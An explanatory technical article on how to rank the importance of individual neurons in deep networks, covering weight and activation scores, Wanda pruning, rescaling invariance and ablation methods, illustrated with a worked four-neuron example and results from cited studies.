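# Identifying the neurons that drive task-specific decisions in deep networks

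## What counts as a neuron, a task and a decision

A deep neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple elements called hidden neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, so nobody knows in advance what any one neuron does. When a network labels a photograph "ski resort", or continues "The keys on the table" with "are", researchers may want to know which neurons produced that answer. This knowledge can help them check what evidence the network relies on, shrink the network, or change one behaviour without disturbing the rest. Many methods now rank neurons by importance, but they often give different rankings for the same network because they define importance differently.

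### From weighted sums to a decision

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. The result is the neuron's activation. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The inputs 3 and 4 give a total of 2.5, so the activation is 2.5. The inputs 1 and 4 give a total of −1.5, so the activation is 0.

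Without the nonlinearity, ranking neurons would be almost trivial. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the algebra for two stacked layers that only take weighted sums:

$$(XW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2 = X(W_1W_2) + (b_1W_2 + b_2)$$

The right-hand side is a single layer. In such a network, each neuron would add a fixed multiple of its activation to the output regardless of the other neurons, so one could read off its share directly. With ReLUs between the layers, a neuron's contribution can depend on the other neurons' activations, and the methods differ in how they handle this.

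An image classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the three exponentials, which gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. "Decision" means only the class with the largest logit, here chicken. A language model works the same way, except that its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

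Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all three animals' logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference of 1.2 between the chicken and cat logits makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the classifier is right when the margin is positive.

### Weights, filters and MLP neurons

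The smallest thing one can rank is a single weight, the strength of one connection. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero in small language models and recorded where the predictions changed. In the circuit diagrams of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the nodes include individual neurons, and each edge is one nonzero entry in a weight matrix. One of their circuits, which handles quotation marks, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In ordinary networks, a single neuron has far more incoming and outgoing weights than this circuit has edges. Setting a neuron's activation to zero has the same effect as cutting all its outgoing weights at once, so a finding about one weight does not carry over to the neuron at either end.

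Image networks mostly use convolutional filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, so it produces a map of activations rather than a single number. Counting a whole filter as one neuron makes sense because one set of weights produces the entire map. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, treat the filter as the basic unit and remove one by setting its output to zero at every position. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, score the individual positions and add up those scores to get a total for each of 5,484 filters.

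Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The MLP expands the vector into a much wider intermediate layer, applies the nonlinearity there, and then projects the result back down to the original width. A neuron is one coordinate of the wide layer, read after the nonlinearity and before the projection. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the MLP's output as a sum over these neurons:

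$$y = \sum_i H_i V_i$$

$H_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, a single number that varies with the input. $V_i$ is that neuron's row of output weights, a vector that stays the same for every input. The activation therefore sets how much of a fixed vector enters the output. Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) sets out, two weighted sums feed each neuron. One of them passes through the nonlinearity, and the activation is the product of the two. (Such an activation can be negative, which a ReLU's cannot.)

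One reason to read neurons before the projection is that each coordinate after it mixes all the neurons of the layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suggest that the coordinates before the projection are more natural units because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. They searched Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, for the components behind subject-verb agreement, and needed about a hundred times fewer when they read activations before the projection than after it. This result comes from short templated sentences.

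In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons each (the smallest has 40 layers of 32,768), so even the top 0.1% of a ranking contains more than a thousand neurons. MLP neurons also raise a problem similar to the one with filters, because each neuron produces a separate activation at every token. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two components. Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token before the answer, which would miss a neuron that affects the answer earlier, while the model is processing the word "keys". Researchers also dispute whether a single neuron is a sensible unit at all, given that a network can spread one concept over many neurons (superposition).

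### Quantity and distribution of interest

To ask which neurons matter, one must specify what to explain and over which inputs. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls these the quantity of interest and the distribution of interest. The quantity of interest is a number, such as a class's logit. The distribution of interest is the set of inputs over which importance is measured, with some inputs possibly counting more than others.

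One can use cat's logit to explain why a network chose "cat", and cat's logit minus dog's to explain why it chose "cat" rather than "dog". A neuron that detects fur and adds 2 to both logits would rank high for the first question but be irrelevant to the second. Leino and colleagues give an example using a photograph that their network labelled "sports car". They ranked filters by how sensitive the chosen quantity was to each one. For the "sports car" score alone, the top two filters picked out a wheel and the side of the car. For the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the top filter picked out the hard roof. The evidence comes from looking at only a few images, but the result is what one would hope for, since convertibles have wheels too.

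Even the question "why cat?" is ambiguous, because a class score can be a logit or a probability. In the textbook's example, lowering cat's logit from 1.0 to 0 raises chicken's probability from 0.69 to 0.79 while chicken's logit stays at 2.2. A neuron that only lowers cat's logit therefore affects chicken's probability but not its logit. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the logit of the top class, whereas Leino and colleagues use the softmax output in their sports car example, so their scores would not be strictly comparable even on the same network.

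Accuracy, another common choice, changes only when a decision changes. Removing a neuron could cut the margin on every image from 4 to 0.5 and leave accuracy the same. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the error is a step function of the margin, flat everywhere except at the jump. Methods that rely on small changes therefore need a smooth quantity such as a logit, while methods that remove neurons outright can use accuracy.

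Researchers usually measure a language model's decision as the difference between two logits, such as "are" minus "is". But Arora and colleagues switch to the sum of the five largest logits when they trace how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A neuron that raised all five logits equally would score well on that sum even though it did nothing to put Austin ahead of the other four candidates.

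The distribution of interest matters just as much. If it is one image, the ranking explains one prediction. If it is all images of cats, the ranking explains how the network recognises cats, and if it is the whole test set, the ranking finds neurons that are useful for the whole task. Neurons that matter a lot for one class can matter little for the whole task. Bau and colleagues studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. They removed the 20 filters whose individual removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

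That contrast is partly arithmetic, because if the classes are equally common, getting every ski resort wrong can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The observed drop was 0.7 points, so the 20 filters also contributed slightly to classifying other scenes.

Tasks for a language model have to be constructed more deliberately. Han and colleagues define each of their 46 tasks as a set of paired prompts that are nearly identical but have different correct answers. For agreement, a pair might be "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", and for addition, "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The agreement task has 1,100 pairs. They keep only the pairs on which the model gets both answers right. This choice restricts the input distribution, so the resulting neurons explain the model's successes and may explain little about its mistakes.

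A wide distribution can also hide effects that are specific to a few kinds of input. In a model trained on simple stories, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a weight whose removal mostly affected predictions around words such as "called" and "shouted". Such an effect nearly disappears when averaged over all the text, but the weight may matter a good deal in dialogue.

Three more terms recur in nearly every method. Ablation means setting a neuron's activation to a fixed or substituted value, often zero, and measuring how the quantity of interest changes. The gradient with respect to a neuron is the rate at which that quantity changes for small changes in the neuron's activation. A baseline input is a reference input, such as a black image, against which a method measures contributions.

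Choosing a baseline is partly a matter of judgement. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use an all-zero image, because zero is the background. For DNA sequences, which have no such background, one baseline they use is the average frequency of each of the four letters.

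### A network of four neurons

A tiny artificial network makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. It has four hidden neurons with one input each, $h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)$. The inputs are 6, 4, 10 and 1. All are positive, so the activations are the same numbers, $h = (6, 4, 10, 1)$. The output is

$$m = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 4) + 0.1\,h_3 - h_4$$

which comes to 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. One can read $m$ as cat's logit minus dog's, so that cat wins whenever $m$ is positive. The quantity of interest is $m$, and the distribution of interest is this single input. The baseline is the all-zero input, where every activation is zero and $m = 0$, a tie between cat and dog. Explaining the decision then means accounting for the rise from 0 to 4.

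The minimum may look out of place in a ReLU network, but one extra ReLU is enough to build it. Write $s = h_1 + h_2$. Then

$$\min(s, 4) = s - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 4)$$

If $s$ is at most 4, the ReLU term is zero and the result is $s$. If $s$ is larger, the ReLU term equals the excess over 4, and subtracting it leaves 4. On the input above, $s = 10$ and the result is 10 − 6 = 4. The extra ReLU sits between the four neurons and the output and is not one of the neurons to rank.

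The first two neurons are redundant because their sum is capped at 4 and either one can reach the cap by itself. Here $h_1$ exceeds 4 and $h_2$ equals 4. Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar example, in which the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and both inputs equal 1. The redundancy depends on the input as well as on the wiring. With inputs of 1, 2, 10 and 1, the sum $s$ is 3, which is below the cap, so $m = 3$ depends on both neurons.

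The third neuron has the largest activation of the four but only a weak effect on the output, because its output weight is just 0.1. The fourth has the smallest activation and a weight of −1, so its activity lowers $m$ and brings the network closer to answering "dog".

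## Weight size, activation size and their product

The ways to rank neurons that take the least compute use either the trained weights alone or one pass of data through the network. They need no gradients or removal experiments.

### Scores from weights or activations alone

For a single weight, the simplest score is its absolute value. Magnitude pruning, a long-standing way to shrink networks, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) extends the idea to a whole filter by adding up the absolute values of all its weights, which gives the filter's L1 norm. A filter with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 has an L1 norm of 0.8. The reasoning is that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations. (Zhou and colleagues did find a link between a filter's L1 norm and accuracy on individual classes.)

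*Pruning Filters while Training for Efficiently Optimizing Deep Learning Networks* (2020) describes a method that scores each filter directly by its mean activation over the whole training set and removes the filters with the lowest means. With ReLUs, the activation maps of these filters are often mostly zeros.

A filter's L1 norm is the same for every input, class and task, whereas mean activation depends on the inputs used to compute it. One can therefore tailor mean activation to a task, for example by computing it only on cat photographs.

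In the four-neuron network, every incoming weight is 1, so all four neurons have the same L1 norm. Neuron $h_3$ has the largest activation, 10, followed by $h_1$ with 6, $h_2$ with 4 and $h_4$ with 1. Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have an outgoing weight of 1, their coefficient in the sum $s$. Multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight gives 6 for $h_1$, 4 for $h_2$, 1 for $h_3$ and −1 for $h_4$, so $h_3$ drops from first place to third.

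### The product in pruning

The best-known use of this product is Wanda, a pruning rule. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because magnitude pruning worked badly on large language models. Suppose a neuron computes $0.5x_1 + 2x_2$, with $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 1$, for a total of 52. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight, 0.5, and leave a total of 2, whereas removing the weight of 2 would leave 50. The paper cites earlier work showing that inputs can be this uneven in language models above roughly 6 billion parameters, where a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest.

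Wanda scores the weight that connects input $j$ to neuron $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The second factor is the norm of input $j$, the square root of the sum of its squared values over a sample of text. The rule then removes each neuron's lowest-scoring incoming weights and keeps the rest without retraining them.

Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between (lower is better). The intact model scored 5.68. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity to 17.29, and Wanda raised it to 7.26. SparseGPT, a much slower method that also adjusts the surviving weights, reached 7.22. When Wanda removed 70% of the weights, perplexity rose to 84.50.

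The rule changes two things at once, the score and the group of weights that compete with each other. Sun and colleagues varied them separately, again removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B:

| Score | Weights compete within the whole layer | Within one receiving neuron | Within one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| Weight size × input norm | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

In the last column, weights are compared only with others that share the same input, so the input norm is a common factor and both scores give the same ranking. Restricting the comparison this way cuts the perplexity of magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 8.86 without measuring any activations. This suggests that weight size is a poor score mainly when the weights being compared have inputs that differ in scale.

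The Wanda score exactly measures how much removing a single weight changes a layer's weighted sums. Removing $W_{ij}$ changes neuron $i$'s weighted sum by $-W_{ij}X_j$ and changes no other sum in the layer. Ilin and Richtárik (2026) point out in *QK-Wanda* that the total squared change is therefore $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, which is the square of the score.

However, these errors do not simply add together when several weights are removed. If two inputs always equal 1 and their weights are 1 and −1, removing either weight changes the sum by 1, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

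The exact result also covers only the layer's own output, and a score that better preserves an intermediate quantity can still do more damage to the final predictions. Ilin and Richtárik extended the score to the query and key weights of attention, which together determine how strongly each token draws on the others. When they removed 80% of these weights from Llama-3.1-70B, their score preserved the query–key products better than Wanda did, with an error of 3.27% against 5.27%. But perplexity on the WikiText test set was worse, at 18.89 with their score and 4.98 with Wanda.

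Wanda is still a standard point of comparison. Ilin and Richtárik used it as the baseline on 15 models in October 2026, and *ROSE* (2026) places it among the main methods that prune without retraining. *Wanda++* (2025) adds a gradient term to Wanda's score.

Wanda's advantage over plain weight size depends on the model, though. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) removed 20% of the weights from two models that reason at length before answering. With up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, s1.1-7B solved 81% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark after Wanda and 64% after magnitude pruning. On Qwen3-8B, the two methods gave comparable results. At 20%, it may be easy to find enough weights that hardly matter with either score.

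Pruning usually discards the lowest-scoring weights, but *ConceptPrune* (2024) removes the highest-scoring ones to eliminate a concept from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It computes the same product over a set of prompts. The score depends on the choice of prompts because it includes the input norms, whereas weight size is the same for any prompts.

### Rescaling a neuron

There is also a mathematical reason why neither weight size nor activation size can define importance. For any positive $c$,

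$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ca) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$$

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ therefore multiplies its activation by $c$. If one also divides its outgoing weights by $c$, the two changes cancel, and every later number in the network stays the same. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the formal definition of this operation, which one can apply to each hidden neuron with a different $c$. The table shows its effect on $h_3$:

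| $c$ | Incoming weight | Activation | Outgoing weight | Activation × outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Of the four neurons, $h_3$ has the largest activation and the smallest outgoing weight in the first row, and the smallest activation and the largest outgoing weight in the last. The three networks give the same output on every input, including this one, where $m = 4$. If importance is about how the network reaches its decisions, $h_3$ should be equally important in all three. Only the product meets this requirement, because $(ca)(w/c) = aw$.

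The same reasoning shows why Wanda's score works well with its choice to rank weights within each receiving neuron. Rescaling the neuron that supplies an input multiplies the input norm by $c$ and divides the weight by $c$, so the score is unchanged. Rescaling the receiving neuron multiplies all its incoming weights by $c$, which changes their scores but not their order. Neither operation therefore changes a ranking within one receiving neuron, but the second can change a ranking across the whole layer.

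A similar argument applies to the gated MLPs of recent language models, where one of the two weighted sums that determine each activation does not pass through the nonlinearity. Multiplying the weights in that sum by $c$ and dividing the neuron's output weights by $c$ does not change the model's function. Here $c$ can also be negative, so neither the size nor the sign of an activation means much without the output weights.

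In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) rescaled each neuron in the last hidden layer of two image classifiers by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, then compared which half of the neurons each score would keep before and after rescaling. Agreement is the number of neurons in both halves divided by the number in either, which is about 0.33 for two random halves. In the smaller classifier, agreement was 0.35 for ranking by activation variance and 0.36 for ranking by magnitude. A score that multiplies the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights kept exactly the same neurons every time.

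(This score uses variance because a neuron with a constant activation is replaceable. One can remove it and add its fixed contribution to the next layer's biases.)

But training does not normally produce such extreme scales, and without the artificial rescaling the scores differ much less. Asiaee removed half the channels from the last hidden layer of the other classifier, a ResNet-56, without retraining it. Accuracy was 53.4% with the product score and 52.6% with variance alone.

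Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern for weights in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*. They score a weight by multiplying the absolute weights along each input-to-output path through it, then adding up the products. For the weight into $h_3$, this gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 whatever the value of $c$. On a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, pruning by this score and then retraining gave the same accuracy as magnitude pruning. After random rescaling, magnitude pruning removed different weights and accuracy fell sharply, while pruning by the path score would still remove the same ones.

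The rescaling argument rules out weight size and activation size as definitions of importance, but they can still be usable guides in networks as training produces them. Pruning results are also a weak test of any importance score. In Asiaee's experiment, a small vision transformer that kept a random quarter of the neurons in its final MLP reached 85.3% accuracy after retraining, slightly above the intact model's 84.6%.

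### Where the product falls short

When a neuron feeds directly into the logits, each logit is a bias plus a sum of activations times weights, so the product of the neuron's activation and weight is exactly what the neuron adds to that logit. The neuron's contribution to the difference between two logits is its activation times the difference between its two weights.

For neurons further from the output, the product measures only their contribution to the next layer. In the four-neuron network, $m$ is only 4, but the products 6, 4, 1 and −1 add up to 10 because they don't include the effect of the cap on $h_1 + h_2$.

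One remedy is to start at the output and work backwards. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, do this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score of each later neuron $k$ among the neurons that feed it:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its weight into neuron $k$. A small constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. In the example, the capped sum contributes 4 to $m$, and the rule splits this between $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the ratio 6 to 4. The scores are 2.4, 1.6, 1 and −1, which do add up to 4. The split is partly a convention, since the two neurons are redundant.

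Gerasimou and colleagues compared these scores with raw activations in the last hidden layer of LeNet, a small digit classifier, and found that they differed considerably for the same neurons. They point out that a highly active neuron may be raising the score of a wrong class. Replacing the outgoing weight with the gradient of the quantity of interest also accounts for later layers, and gives a score called gradient times activation.

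### Do large weights matter most in image classifiers?

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether weight size indicates importance. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight. They trained LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 classes), which each contain 60,000 images. They then ranked each network's weights by absolute value, divided the ranking into tenths and ran three tests.

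The first test set one weight at a time to zero and ranked the weights by the resulting loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues then compared this ranking with the ranking by size. Let $C_m$ be the number of weights that fall in the first $m$ tenths of both rankings, and $T$ the number of weights in one tenth. The overlap for tenth $m$ is

$$R_m = \frac{C_m - C_{m-1}}{T}$$

For the top tenth, this is the share of the most damaging weights that are also among the largest. Two unrelated rankings would share 10%. The highest value on CIFAR-10 was just over 25%, and the values for lower tenths were mostly smaller. In an additional experiment, a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices reached 42%.

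Only the figures for the top tenth are easy to interpret. As printed, the formula counts every weight once across the ten tenths, so the ten values must average 100%. Chen and colleagues report much lower values, so they must have used a different calculation, probably one that computes the overlap separately within each tenth.

A more serious problem, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that removing one weight from the larger networks changes accuracy so little that the ranking is mostly noise. Their CIFAR-10 test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values, while ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights. Most weights must therefore tie with thousands of others. We would expect an overlap close to chance even if large weights were the important ones, so the overlap result is more informative for LeNet than for the ResNets.

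In the second test, Chen and colleagues changed all the weights in one tenth at once, by adding or subtracting a constant or by multiplying or dividing, and did the same to random tenths of the network as a control. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding a constant to the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45.18 percentage points, compared with 6.33 for random weights. The drop shrank steadily from 14.70 points for the second-largest tenth to 1.27 for the smallest, so on this measure a weight's size is closely related to its importance.

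Dividing the weights gave an even larger contrast, 79.33 against 3.33. But multiplication and division change large weights by larger amounts, which favours the expected result, as Chen and colleagues note. Adding a constant is a fairer comparison.

The pattern is less regular on Mini-ImageNet. Subtracting a constant in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 15.69 points for the largest tenth, but by 21.37 for each of three different tenths in the lower half of the ranking. The units are also doubtful on this dataset. ResNet-18's accuracy started at only about 40%, so division could not have lowered it by the reported 72.36 points. That figure may be a percentage of the original accuracy.

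The third test zeroed one tenth of the weights, kept them at zero, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Without their largest tenth, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. The abstract reports a much smaller drop, to 10–20% below the original accuracy. When any other tenth was removed, the networks recovered their original accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. Chen and colleagues caution that removing the largest weights may take away too much of the network's capacity. The number of weights removed cannot fully explain the result, though, because every tenth contained the same number.

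They then divided the largest tenth of the weights more finely. In the ResNets, removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights caused lasting damage, while retraining almost fully repaired the damage from removing the other bands. If this holds up, the great majority of large weights are replaceable, and magnitude pruning works because most small weights are dispensable rather than because most large ones are essential.

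Chen and colleagues give no variance estimates or significance tests, so it is unclear how stable the position of this band is. The rescaling argument also applies to ResNets, so rescaling could change which weights belong to the top 0.1% without changing any prediction. The result also does not identify any neurons. In ResNet-18, the top 0.1% is about 12,000 individual weights, and the experiments do not show whether they belong to a few filters or are spread across many.

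## Removal: what happens when a neuron is taken out

Weight and activation sizes give only indirect evidence that a neuron matters. Ablation tests this directly. The ablation effect is the quantity of interest before removal minus its value after:

$$E = Q_{\text{intact}} - Q_{\text{ablated}}$$

A positive effect means that the neuron was raising the quantity, and a negative effect means that it was lowering it. In the four-neuron network, $m$ is 4 before any removal. Setting activations to zero gives these effects:

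| Removed | Capped sum | $m$ after removal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | min(4, 4) = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | min(6, 4) = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | min(0, 4) = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $h_3$ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| $h_4$ | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Removing $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone changes nothing because the other one still reaches the cap. A ranking by single removals therefore puts $h_3$ first, even though removing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ erases cat's entire lead over dog. The four single-removal effects also add up to 0, so they don't account for the output of 4. If we measured the effect on the decision itself, all four neurons would score zero, since $m$ stays positive after removing any one of them.

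### What to put in the neuron's place

"Removal" is slightly misleading, because the next layer still needs a number from the neuron. The simplest choice is zero. If a ReLU neuron is often off, later layers have received zeros from it many times in training. But if a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 12, they have never received a zero from it.

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the distribution of interest, so it removes only what varies from input to input. The mean can be a value the neuron never produces. For example, a neuron that always outputs either 0 or 10 might have a mean of 5.

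Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. This value is realistic for the neuron but may be inconsistent with the activations of other neurons. For example, the replaced activation might represent a plural subject while the rest of the network is processing a singular one. A milder version takes the activation from a paired prompt. This causes fewer inconsistencies, but someone has to construct the pairs, and the replacement still carries information about the original input.

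Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(X)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Gradient descent finds the constant $a$ that minimizes this loss. Li and Janson reason that replacing an activation deletes information about the input and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Any constant deletes all the information, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

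The choice of replacement value can change the sign of an effect. Suppose the distribution of interest consists of the two inputs used earlier, (6, 4, 10, 1) with $m = 4$ and (1, 2, 10, 1) with $m = 3$. On the second input, setting $h_1$ to zero lowers $m$ to 2, an effect of 1. Setting $h_1$ to its mean, 3.5, lifts the sum above the cap and raises $m$ to 4, an effect of −1. Setting $h_1$ to 1 leaves $m$ unchanged on both inputs, so $h_1$ is dispensable under optimal ablation.

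Neuron $h_3$ outputs 10 on both inputs, so mean ablation gives it an effect of 0, whereas zero ablation gives it an effect of 1. I would not call either result wrong, because zero ablation measures everything $h_3$ adds to $m$, while mean ablation measures only what its variation adds.

Li and Janson compared replacement values on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed one component at a time, either an attention head (one of several parallel units in the attention part of a layer) or a whole MLP. For the median component, the damage with the optimal constant was 11% of the damage with zero, 18% of that with resampling and 33% of that with the mean. On this task, most of the apparent importance under zero ablation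 came from the replacement value.

The ranking can be reversed in image networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed growing numbers of filters from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that setting the filters' activations to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that these filters use ReLUs, so zero is the normal signal that a feature is absent, whereas the mean signals that the feature is weakly present in every image. The outputs of attention heads and whole MLPs have no natural "off" value.

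Even a fixed rule such as "set it to zero" can amount to a different intervention on each input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise for paired prompts. Let a neuron's activation be $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on its partner, which has the opposite answer. A replacement value $v$ then corresponds to the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

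The dose is 1 if the activation is unchanged, 0 at the midpoint between the two prompts, and −1 if the neuron takes its partner's value. With activations of 6 and 2, zero ablation gives a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. With activations of 6 and 5, it gives −11. The activations differ less in the second pair, yet zero ablation pushes the neuron much further outside its usual range.

The choice of replacement value does not always affect the conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed sets of neurons and larger components from five language models by setting them to zero. Their conclusions held when they used means instead of zeros.

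### Necessity, sufficiency and recovery

Removal experiments can test whether a set of neurons is necessary for a task, meaning that removing it harms performance, or sufficient, meaning that the network can still perform the task when everything outside the set is removed. They can also test recovery, which is whether the network can relearn the task after the removal.

In the four-neuron network, $h_1$ is sufficient but not necessary. With the other three neurons at zero, $m = \min(6, 4) = 4$, which is the original output. The same is true of $h_2$. The pair is both necessary and sufficient for cat to win. Neuron $h_3$ is not necessary for the decision, and by itself it gives $m = 1$, which is less than the full output.

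Tests of sufficiency depend even more on the replacement value, because they replace nearly the whole network. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections that could perform the name task while every other connection carried a replacement value. When they kept 1,000 connections, the best set they found using optimal constants had 62% lower loss than the best set using means, and 88% lower than the best using resampling. A set can therefore look insufficient only because the rest of the network is sending it misleading values.

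Recovery after retraining reflects what the network could learn, so it reveals little about how the trained network made its decisions. In separate experiments, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed a quarter of the filters from each of the two most important convolutional layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. After one epoch of retraining, top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest scores) was within one percentage point of the original. They then alternated removal and retraining until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within four points of the original.

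The removed filters had mattered, since accuracy fell sharply before the retraining. The network could simply learn to do without them.

### Why a removal needs a control

Removing a thousand neurons may harm a model whichever thousand they are. To show that a particular set matters, one needs to compare it with other sets of the same size. Li and Subramani draw a random control set from the units outside the set under test and define necessity as

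$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control} - \text{accuracy without set}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% intact, 40% without the chosen neurons and 85% without the control neurons. The necessity of the chosen neurons is (85 − 40)/90 = 0.5. If accuracy without the control neurons were also 40%, the necessity would be zero, even though removing the chosen neurons lowers accuracy by 50 points.

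The control set must also have the same mix of unit types as the tested set. In Llama-3.2-3B, whole MLPs are about 4% of the components that Li and Subramani considered, but up to 41% of the sets they tested. A control drawn without regard to type would consist almost entirely of attention heads, and the comparison would mostly show that removing an MLP does more damage than removing a head.

The individual neurons chosen for removal were those that an attribution score ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples. Removing them did clearly more damage than removing the controls on four of six tasks, including addition and science questions. On the name task, removing them left accuracy unchanged. Either the score selected the wrong neurons or the rest of the model could do the task without them, and removal alone does not show which.

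Controls matched for size and type can still differ from the selected neurons in other ways. The selected neurons may have much larger activations, in which case setting them to zero disturbs the network more. A stricter control would also match activation magnitude.

### Redundancy

As the table for the four-neuron network shows, the main weakness of single removals is that redundant neurons can each score zero. Meyes and colleagues looked for such redundancy in a small digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 94.6% accuracy. Removing one neuron at a time lowered accuracy by about 1 to 44.5 percentage points. When they removed neurons in pairs, some pairs had a joint effect larger than the sum of the two single effects. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were classified correctly when either neuron was removed alone but incorrectly when both were removed.

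They interpret this as redundancy, meaning that either neuron can supply the feature the network needs. But the same pattern can appear in accuracy even if the neurons share no feature. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 5, to which two neurons contribute 3 each. Removing one leaves a margin of 2, so the answer is still correct, while removing both leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. The neurons' effects on the margin add up, and the excess appears only because accuracy doesn't change until the margin crosses zero. Repeating the pairwise test with logits would separate the two explanations.

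Removing two neurons together can also improve accuracy. For another pair, this raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, while removing the neurons separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

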